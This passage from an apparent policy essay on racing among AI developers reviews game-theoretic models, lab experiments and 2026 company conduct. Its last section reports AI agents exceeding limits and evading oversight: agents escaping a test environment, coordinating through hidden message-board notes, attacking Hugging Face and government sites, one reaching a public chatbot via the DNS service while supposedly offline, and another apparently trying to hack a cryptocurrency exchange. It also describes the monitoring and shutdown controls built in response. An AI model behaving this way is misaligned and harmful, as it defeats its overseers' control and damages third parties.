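One lab slowing down alone achieves even less. If one of the three adopts the very slow pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about a quarter as large as if the rule bound all three. The slower lab also gives up most of its chance at the prize, so a voluntary promise to go slowly would probably not last.

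Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, under which six AI and chip companies agreed in September 2026 to voluntary safety audits but no limit on speed. If the audits led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule on speed accompanied the same safety work. Labs would respond to the extra safety by racing harder, putting all their remaining compute into capability research and leaving none for customers. No real company would accept that, so the exact figure deserves little trust. More generally, though, making a race safer also makes speeding up less risky. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

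Full publication works much better. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and each would fully share the danger it added to. Labs would then slow to the same pace as under the common rule, without a merger. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read whatever they published. A joint project would also share findings among its members, but it could keep them from everyone else.

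### Rivals who watch each other

Gan's labs choose their research share once, but the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only if the leading firm's capability is above the threshold. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α with its own capability and shrink at a rate β with its rival's.

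Firms can race at top speed, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does. What they do depends on how dangerous racing is:

- When the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), both firms race. They earn more by racing together than by pacing together, even after allowing for the chance of disaster.
- When it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both would earn more by pacing, but each prefers to race if it expects the other to. Either pattern can persist.
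- When it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can persist and permanent racing cannot. Even against a rival that always races, the leader would do better to slow down for a while.

Racing moves capability ahead of safety at a speed of 1 − g. The lower cutoff compares the danger with what the firms gain by advancing together, and the upper one compares it with what a firm gains by advancing alone.

In one example, g is 0.5, α is 2 and β is 1, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the danger is 0.9. Two level firms that pace together each earn 0.40, in units of their starting profits, and two that race each earn about 0.345. But a firm with a small lead that slows down against a rival committed to racing, then speeds up once the rival catches up, earns 0.340. It would therefore rather race, even though both firms would be better off if neither did.

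The firms can escape this trap if each promises to pace for as long as the other does, and to race forever if the other speeds up. The threat works whenever both prefer joint pacing to joint racing. But if capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing, because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

A merger would therefore help most when the danger is moderate. When the danger is low, a merged firm that earned the two firms' combined profits would also race. When it is high, separate firms already have good reason to hold back. In between, a merger would guarantee the better outcome, though rivals that could see each other's progress might also reach it.

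Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. If safety advances at half of top speed, a firm that races in secret for six months gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. When danger is high, pacing can be sustained whatever the delay, and when danger is low, it fails however short the delay is. In the middle range, it can be sustained only if the delay is shorter than some critical length. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies, so that rivals learn about progress before release. Members of a joint project would get this information automatically, provided that none of them kept a secret program.

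### Reasons to hurry that a merger leaves in place

A merger stops its members from competing with one another for the prize, and makes them take into account the danger they create for one another. People outside the project would still bear some of the danger without having a say, though there would be fewer of them if many states joined. Pressure from non-members would remain, and the project would have its own reasons to hurry.

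The first is impatience for the benefits. In Gan's model, a single decision-maker slows down until the benefit of another month's delay no longer outweighs its impatience, so the table of results also shows how impatient a joint project would have to be to behave like a race. In the baseline, the decision-maker values success a year from now at 97% of success today. If that figure were 91%, the project would take 55 months and accept a 12% risk. At 72%, it would take about 37 months and accept a 33% risk. At 37%, it would move as fast as three racing labs. Most governments are probably not that impatient about most things, but one that expected to lose power next year might be.

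Political deadlines work in a similar way. If a common rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best result in Gan's model is 30 months and a 47% risk. Gan uses this limit to represent a rival catching up, but a funding deadline or an election would have the same effect.

The people in charge may also gain personally from finishing early. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as reasons some people might want to speed things up. In a joint project, a director might want to launch the system before retiring, and researchers might want credit for building it. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), Binder found that even selfish decision-makers who value their own survival should accept greater risks than would be reasonable for humanity.

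Finally, rivalry between the project's research teams would recreate the contest on a smaller scale if each team controlled its own speed. Gan's figures suggest that the risk can be high even with a smaller prize. It is still 49% when the prize is a quarter of what the labs stand to gain instead of half. A director could prevent this by setting one pace for all the teams, but would have to know what each team was doing and be willing to overrule the fastest.

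### When a planner without rivals would still gamble

Even a perfectly public-spirited project might accept a high risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) considers a planner who has no rivals and cares equally about everyone. In the simplest version, using advanced AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of human extinction each year. The planner must decide how many years to use it.

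The answer depends on how much people value being alive compared with being richer. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less need for extra money. The planner should continue until the ratio reaches growth divided by risk, which is 10 in this case.

If the value of extra money falls slowly as people get richer (log utility), the ratio reaches 10 only after consumption has grown 55-fold, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value falls faster, as many economists assume, the ratio reaches 10 after consumption rises 57%, which takes four and a half years and carries a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk of extinction is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner should not use the AI at all under either assumption.

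The prospect of longer lives raises the acceptable risk more than the prospect of greater wealth does. In a second version of the model, the planner faces a single, immediate risk of extinction. Under the more cautious assumption about money, the planner would accept a risk of about 5% for faster growth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the planner would accept 29%. The gap arises because even infinite wealth has limited value to someone who is already comfortable, while an extra century of life is the same kind of good as the life being risked.

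Caring more about the distant future lowers the acceptable risk if AI only makes people richer. If AI also extends lives, caring more about the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones points out that these calculations leave out safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses and, after correcting an error in the code, found cases in which some pause is best.

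Bostrom focuses on waiting and considers only the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If aligned superintelligence could cure ageing, they might live for about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately would then give them a higher life expectancy than never building it, as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives a life expectancy of about 40 years.

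That figure is the point at which a gamble beats never building superintelligence, and waiting for a better gamble may be better still. In Bostrom's basic timing model, a fraction m₀ of people die each year before the launch (1 in 40) and a fraction m₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). Safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe at a continuous rate r. The best moment to launch is when the remaining risk has fallen to

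(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, it is worth waiting until the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but about 2% of people, who might otherwise have been saved, would die during that year. If research halves the risk each year, the threshold is about 3%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the wait would be about nine years in the slower case and four in the faster one.

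Much of the apparent disagreement between Bostrom and Gan is about how well safety research works, which helps explain why Bostrom seems so much less cautious. Gan's baseline assumes that a year of safety research removes almost two-thirds of the danger at a given capability. At that rate, Bostrom's formula implies that it is best to launch once the risk falls to only about 2%, which takes a little over three years from a starting risk of 75%. The comparison is rough because the models measure danger differently.

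Bostrom expects safety research to work best once researchers have the finished system to study, with quick gains in the first months and slower ones later. He therefore advises reaching AGI quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"). MacAskill's plan to move faster at first and slow down later follows the same logic.

The restriction to existing people matters a great deal, because a planner who also valued the generations that extinction would prevent could reasonably wait much longer. The forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* notes that Bostrom set aside the question of what timing would minimise existential risk. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says the analysis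 does not by itself support any particular policy.

A single project could also wait too long. Bostrom worries that a dominant developer or an international body might keep postponing the launch whenever the date came near. With several competitors, one of them would probably go ahead. Supporters of a joint project want to remove that competitive pressure, so they would need another way to ensure that a pause ended once it had served its purpose.

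### What caution would cost

A project that could not lose its lead could reduce the risk substantially with a modest loss of service to customers, if safety research works about as well as Gan assumes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving compute from customers to safety research without slowing capability research. If customers give up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months' worth, the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in the milder case. Doing more of this safety work early is best, because the knowledge gained then protects against everything that follows.

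Slowing capability research may free up the compute with even less loss. This depends on whether the chips it uses could serve customers as soon as the research was finished. If they could, customers would lose a lot from the delay, and it is usually better to take the compute from customers instead. But according to one company's accounts for 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to things other than serving paying customers. Given that share, Gan finds that slowing research causes the smaller loss.

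In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a lab could keep risk to about 1% a month and still deliver every new capability within a year of its full-speed date. Without any safety research, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit. Researchers would have to halve it almost six times, which would take about 17 months with all compute devoted to safety. The lab has at most 30 months, the original 18 plus the extra year. It could therefore meet both the limit and the deadlines only if safety research were at least 57% as productive as in the baseline, and nobody has measured how productive it is.

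One workable plan is to stop capability research for up to a year and then follow the original schedule. Compute quadruples in a year, so the lab would then need only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to make progress at the original speed. If it put the rest into safety, the risk would be about 8%, even with safety research roughly 30% less productive than in the baseline. With the same 30 months but only 5% of compute for safety, the risk was 47%. So extra time helps much more when a project also moves its resources into safety.

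Under this plan, customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. If safety research is as productive as the baseline assumes, stopping for seven and a half months is enough, and the loss falls to about 4%.

A competing company could hardly agree to the stricter version, because its customers would get nothing for the first two years and would go to a rival, and the company would lose the revenue that funds its research. A joint project with public funding and no close rival could survive the two-year delay. But its leaders would have to justify the delay to the voters and finance ministries paying for the project, with no product to show them and the absence of a disaster as the main benefit.

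## Laboratory experiments on racing and on avoiding a dangerous threshold

The models so far assume that developers work out their best strategy or copy whoever is earning most. Experiments can test whether people behave that way, although the participants are volunteers playing for small sums. In race experiments, players compete for a prize and can move faster by taking risks. In threshold experiments, everyone in a group loses money if the group as a whole shows too little restraint, which is closer to the problem members of a joint project would face among themselves.

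### People playing rival developers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited paid volunteers through the website Prolific, and 340 of them finished. The volunteers played in pairs, each running a company in a technology race. Every round, both players chose at the same time between a safe move, which took them forward 1 step, and an unsafe move, which took them forward 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an expected length of nine. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

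Unsafe moves also earned more points each round. Two safe players got 1 point each and two unsafe players got 2 each. If only one was unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. At the end, only a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a winner who had played unsafe in two-thirds of the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 40% chance of a setback.

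After the first round, players chose the unsafe move 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that people who liked gambles would take more risks, but neither prediction held. They added the 10% version later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% version. The difference between the 10% version and the others is not statistically significant after adjusting for nationality and other characteristics. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that racers become more careful when the danger to themselves increases, which is an assumption in most of the race models.

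The opponent's last move was a better predictor. For a player who was roughly level, had just played safe, and would otherwise have played unsafe half the time, the estimated chance of playing unsafe rises to about 65% after an unsafe move by the opponent. Part of this effect may be due to some pairs being more reckless than others. When the analysis gives each pair its own general level of recklessness, the estimate falls to about 57% and the effect just misses statistical significance.

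The evidence that falling behind leads to more unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players played safe, a player who would play unsafe half the time when level would do so about 57% of the time when a full step behind and 43% when a full step ahead. A player falls a full step behind by playing safe for two rounds against an unsafe opponent. The effect is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis excludes each player's first move. After a player's own unsafe move, the pattern reverses, with slightly more unsafe play by those ahead. This may be because unsafe moves are longer, so habitual risk-takers tend to be in the lead.

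The experiment found a small and uncertain effect of position in the race. A large effect would have been good evidence for a joint project, because a merger would stop its members from falling behind one another. The experiment also has no version in which someone develops the technology alone or the two companies merge, so we cannot tell how many of the unsafe moves were due to having a rival and how many people would have made anyway with £2 at stake.

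### When safe and unsafe play are both stable

Fernández Domingos and Han also worked out what players should do if they cared only about their expected earnings. If r is the maximum risk and each player follows one policy throughout, a player's expected points are:

| | Opponent always safe | Opponent always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − r) | 68 × (1 − r) |

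Two safe players do better than two unsafe ones once r is above 13%. But safe play is the best reply to a safe opponent only when r is above about 52%, because below that the prize is worth the risk. Unsafe play is the best reply to an unsafe opponent until r reaches about 92%. Between 52% and 92%, each player does best by matching the other, so all-safe and all-unsafe play are both stable.

At a maximum risk of 60%, two safe players expect 59 points each and two unsafe players expect 27 each. A player who expects the other to play unsafe does better by playing unsafe too, because playing safe would earn only 5.4 points. A merged company could choose the better outcome. Separate companies could also reach it if each had good reason to trust the other, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model could in that model's middle range of danger.

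The safe outcome becomes more fragile when players can react to each other. Against someone who always plays safe, an opponent can make one unsafe move, play safe afterwards, and win by half a step. In a nine-round race where the maximum risk of a setback is 90%, that one move carries only a 10% risk. Always playing safe is therefore never stable when players can use such strategies. With a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, the stable strategies all begin with an unsafe move, but at 90% the stable strategy is to begin safely and then copy the opponent.

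That last strategy works for a reason that would not carry over to AI. Against an unsafe opponent, it leaves the player half a step behind, where setbacks cannot happen, so losing is safe. In a real race, a catastrophe caused by the winner could also harm the company that lost, a risk the experiment leaves out.

### Language models in the same race

A month later, a follow-up paper, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), tested seven language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the same game, with each model playing against itself. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time, compared with 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

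Claude Opus 5 and people had similar averages but played differently. The researchers grouped the move sequences by similarity and found eleven common patterns. People used all eleven, while every Claude Opus 5 run fit one of two. The model almost always played unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high, so its play changed with the risk far more than people's did.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three, four and five companies. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rises or falls steadily with the number of companies, and the figures are hard to compare because the income available each round stays the same however many companies share it. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 0.33 points a round in a race of three, earns nothing in a race of four, and loses 0.2 in a race of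 five. A model might therefore take more risks in a larger group because playing safe earns less, regardless of any effect of having more rivals. These races cannot settle whether more developers usually mean more danger, as in Armstrong's model, or whether risk peaks at two developers, as in Polborn's.

In the larger races, position affected how often GPT-5-nano played unsafe but made little difference to GPT-5.4-nano. With no added instructions about character, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 20% of the time when leading or tied for the lead, 30% in the middle and 33% when last. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87% in every position. When the researchers told GPT-5-nano to be a risk-taker, the order reversed, with leaders playing unsafe 63% of the time and the company in last place 50%. They suspect that companies took the lead because they played unsafe, which may also have happened with people.

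Instructing a model to play the boldest character instead of the most cautious one raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers also checked how well a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. They did not run this check on the seven main models. For now, simulated races are a poor guide to what company leaders would do, because the wording of the prompt can determine the result.

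### A danger line that nobody can see

Even if the members of a joint project stopped racing for a prize, each might still prefer that the others make the sacrifices needed to slow down. Economists study this situation using threshold games, which they designed mainly with climate change in mind.

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten cheap chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each, and each chip bought earned every member of the group €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips in total, every member lost €15. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged individual amounts, but neither was binding.

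Eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. In a second version, the students knew the threshold but knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold itself was uncertain, and equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, average purchases fell from 151 chips to 77. Nine of the ten groups bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the tenth had a 7% chance and failed.

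The collapse happens because, when the threshold is uncertain, an expensive chip is worth less to its buyer than it costs. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 135. The tenth can buy the last 15 for €6 and avoid a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the €0.05 that every chip pays. An expensive chip costs €1, so the buyer is €0.80 worse off, even though the chip is worth €2 to the ten players together.

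Talking did not help much. When the threshold was known, 98% of students bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when it was uncertain, 82% bought fewer. Students facing an uncertain threshold also proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, and many later said they had chosen their proposals to encourage others to contribute. An AI company that publicly calls for restraint could have the same motive.

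The same arithmetic predicts how much uncertainty about the threshold a group can tolerate. If the threshold lies somewhere in a range R chips wide, an expensive chip is worth €15/R + €0.05 to its buyer, which covers its price only if R is at most 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested ranges narrower and wider than this. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of being safe. When it was between 140 and 160, every group failed. The share of students who kept their pledges was 80% with the narrower range and 55% with the wider one.

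A later experiment found a weaker effect in a longer game. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) gave 240 people at an Australian university $40 each and put them in groups of six. Over ten rounds, members could pay into a common fund, and if the fund ended below a threshold, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. When the threshold was known to be $120, groups had a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. When it could be anywhere from $0 to $240, they had a 42% chance. An earlier study of the same two versions, which the researchers cite, found chances of 100% and about 42%.

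Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range for the threshold. A warning that it was between $84 and $156 made no difference. A warning that it was between $108 and $132 raised contributions in the second half, and the chance of success was 61%. With only ten groups in each version, that improvement over 42% is not statistically significant. Groups given the narrower range could have made themselves completely safe for $22 a person, but most aimed for about $20, which gave them about an even chance of success.

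### What a single decision-maker would have done

Both teams also calculated how much a group should contribute to maximise its members' combined expected earnings. A merged group that cared only about money would choose this amount, so comparing it with the groups' actual results gives a rough measure of what a merger could achieve.

| Experiment | Threshold | Average chance of avoiding the loss | Chance with one decision-maker |
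|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Dannenberg | 150 chips | 80% | 100% |
| | 145 to 155 | 75% | 100% |
| | 140 to 160 | 0% | 100% |
| | 100 to 200 | 1% | 100% |
| Hurlstone and colleagues | $120 | 90% | 100% |
| | $0 to $240 | 42% | 44% |
| | $84 to $156, from round six | 38% | 100% |
| | $108 to $132, from round six | 61% | 100% |

Merging the players into a single decision-maker would have helped most where the threshold was uncertain but the players could afford complete safety. It would have achieved almost nothing in the game where the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, because complete safety would have cost the players everything they had. A single decision-maker in that game would have paid in about $107 and accepted a 56% chance of disaster. The groups paid in $101 on average, so free-riding explains little of their failure. A joint AI project could be in the same position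 if nobody had any idea which capabilities were dangerous and stopping meant giving up most of the benefits of AI.

The calculations also suggest that a partial merger could help, in theory. If s players in the chip game merged into a bloc that counted all its members' losses, each expensive chip would be worth s times as much to the buyer. Cooperation could then survive a range of up to 15s/(1 − 0.05s) chips. Merging the ten players into five pairs would raise this limit from 16 to 33, and merging them into two blocs of five would raise it to 100, just enough for the most uncertain version of the game. This is more encouraging than the Armstrong model, in which most of the benefit comes from the final merger, but the chip game has no prize for coming first. No one appears to have tested merged blocs in the laboratory.

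AI developers are much less certain about where the danger lies than any of these students were. They do not agree on how to measure dangerous capability, let alone on a range within 10% of the true value. A joint project could reduce the uncertainty by pooling its members' test results. But Hurlstone and colleagues point out that the best way to locate a threshold is often to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

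### Members voting on a pause

Members of a joint project could behave like one decision-maker or like ten separate students, depending on what each of them still controls. If each government decides for itself how many chips to withhold or which of its own laboratories to close, the members are still playing the threshold game. If they vote on one pace that binds everyone, their incentives change. In the 100 to 200 version of the chip game, a vote for everyone to buy one more expensive chip would cost each player €1, but it would cut the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and bring in €0.50. Together these benefits are worth €2, so even a selfish player should vote for it.

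Hauser, Rand and colleagues, in *Cooperating with the future*, tested binding votes in a harder case, where restraint benefited only other people. Groups of five shared a pool of 100 units, and each person could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, later groups got nothing. When people decided individually, 68% took no more than a fair share of 10, but the pool survived the first group in only 4 of the 18 games that went on to a second, because a few greedy players were enough to empty it.

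The researchers then had each group vote on how much to take and gave every member the median amount. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Voting let the majority restrain the greedy players and reassured people who would hold back only if others did, so the share of people choosing restraint rose to 88%. Voting still worked fairly well when restraint meant giving up more, although each ten-unit cut in the amount a group could safely take lowered a pool's chance of survival by about 15 percentage points.

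But voting rarely preserved the pool unless it bound everyone. In another version, three players followed the median of their own votes while the other two took whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' actual decisions to simulate 15 successive groups. About 84% of the pools survived when the vote bound all five players, compared with 1.5% when it bound only three. In a joint project, the two unbound players could represent outsiders, or members that vote for a pause but keep a secret program running.

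Every player in that experiment had an equal vote and gave up the same amount. In a joint project, the country with the most data centres and the largest AI companies would lose the most from a pause, and might also have the most votes. MacAskill's design gives the United States 52% of the votes, so the other members could not impose a pause without American consent, whether the pause counted as an ordinary question or a major decision. They could stop training without that consent only if continuing to train also required a two-thirds vote, which they could block together.

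## What competing AI companies did about safety in 2025 and 2026

The volunteers in these experiments had a few pounds or euros at stake. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are in a real race, and in 2026 they had several reasons to slow down. Their conduct is the closest available evidence of how frontier AI development goes without a joint project. It is a single case with no control, because nobody can observe how a merged developer would have handled the same year. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies' own accounts.

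### Signs of race pressure

Some companies' safety rules depend partly on what their rivals do. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for models with dangerous capabilities, allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, announce the change, and judge that the change does not meaningfully add to the overall risk. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's. Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a similar exception in 2025. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its promise to stop training if its safeguards fell short, a promise that had applied whatever its rivals did. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense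 while competitors pressed ahead.

Race pressure has clearly affected what companies are willing to promise. These documents are weaker evidence about what the companies do, since neither company has announced using its exception.

The reports of shortened testing are allegations. In April 2025, unnamed people told the *Financial Times* that competition had led OpenAI to cut the time safety testers got with a new model from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the shorter tests missed.

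A better documented failure came in July 2026, when thousands of OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and hundreds of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the agents had worked together for months beforehand, leaving notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff did not know about. OpenAI had been closely monitoring only the work it considered riskiest. It now monitors far more, at considerable expense, which is a plausible reason it did not do so earlier. But OpenAI has not blamed competition for the gap, and a developer with no rivals might also have limited its monitoring to save money.

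Company leaders say that competition makes caution harder. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that labs may need to slow down as AI takes over more research and becomes harder to monitor (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*). These statements are somewhat credible because they invite regulation of the speakers' own companies. They would be more credible if the speakers had nothing to gain, but a rule that slowed every company would also protect whichever one was ahead.

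### OpenAI's two pauses

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced its first training pause, which had already ended. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success, on its newest models intended for release. The pause began in late July, according to Kahn (2026) in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. Customer products and some other research continued during the pause, and OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold afterwards.

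OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the company's slowdown in development to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Preparedness Framework requires stronger safeguards for such a model while it is still in development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. This rule, written more than a year earlier, therefore slowed OpenAI down at an inconvenient time.

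Safety concerns did not delay OpenAI's Astra model for very long. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out critical capabilities and would hold back development until it had the right safeguards. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed the critical rating and described the safeguards for release. Those 25 days may have been enough to prepare the safeguards, but the people who made that judgment worked for OpenAI. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

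The pause changed how OpenAI trains its models. The company put stronger barriers around any work that runs code written by a model, cut more of that work off from the internet, and began using its own models to attack those barriers continuously. It also extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a sufficiently capable model uses tools. Automated detectors check for signs of trouble as the model works and pass anything suspicious to more powerful investigating systems, which are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

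These measures failed within five weeks. On 20 September an agent working on a search task was supposed to be offline, but it could still reach the service that translates website names into numerical addresses, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown did not work, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

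OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until 1 October. It decided to start a new training run with better alignment rather than resume training the model involved. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described stricter controls. Frontier training now takes place without internet access, work stops automatically at any sign that a model has reached the internet, and a research job must stop producing output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

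OpenAI's two pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work while its rivals carry on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described Anthropic in August as releasing some models more slowly or to selected partners first, but not stopping. Still, both pauses followed a serious failure that OpenAI had to fix anyway, and they were too short to set it back much in the race. If they delayed OpenAI by their full length, about 25 days in total, its chance of winning against two equal rivals would fall from 33% to 32% in Gan's model. A year's delay would lower it to 17%, and nobody has yet seen a leading company accept a drop that large.

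### How much the companies paid for safety

OpenAI's clearest figure for its alignment tax is that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. If that work took up a quarter of OpenAI's compute, for instance, monitoring would add only 5% to the total. The company also reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security measures but gives no figures. Experts told *Fortune* that investigating the July attack used an estimated $4 million to $15 million of compute, which is small compared with the cost of frontier training.

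Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026 and cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to Fortune (2026). In race models, competition discourages this kind of shift because the engineers could have been improving products. The size of the sacrifice is hard to judge without knowing how many engineers Anthropic has or how long the reassigned engineers stayed in security.

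Part of the cost of safety was money the companies did not raise. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI might also have had other reasons to postpone the sale, since its agents were attacking government websites that year.

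The share of staff and compute that each company gives to safety would be the most useful number, but no company appears to publish one that outsiders can check. Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean a twentieth or a third. Comparison is harder still because safety work overlaps with work that any company would have to do to avoid being sued, such as keeping a model from attacking other companies. Gan's assumption that labs spend 5% of their compute on safety research is therefore still a guess, as is any claim about how much more a joint project would spend.

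### The race to the top

Competition can also reward safety. Amodei calls this the "race to the top" and gives it as part of the reason for founding Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how it is meant to work. A careful company publishes its safety methods so that others can adopt them. Its reputation attracts talented people, and rivals copy its practices to compete for those people. Its published risk analyses make it easier for the public to supervise the whole industry.

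When new employees say they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these conversations, Amodei says, other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail". This is a founder's account of his own strategy, and outsiders can't easily check it.

Public events give the argument some independent support. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with offices, badges and laptops who can see nearly everything employees can. Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). By the end of the month a White House agreement encouraged similar steps across the industry. The idea had gone from one company's practice to a common aim in under three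 weeks, though legislators alarmed by the summer's incidents were also pressing all the companies to act.

Having several companies also lets outsiders compare their safety practices. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve AI companies published frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded all twelve on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company near the bottom in such a ranking has a reason to improve. A joint project would have no peers, so its critics would have to compare it with what it could have done.

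There is less evidence that rivals expose one another's faults. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment in a pilot, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* recommends expanding this kind of cooperation. But the most damaging discoveries of 2026 came from the companies' own investigations and from independent groups. One of those groups, Transluce, reported signs that an OpenAI agent had tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. Independent groups could also examine a joint project if it let them.

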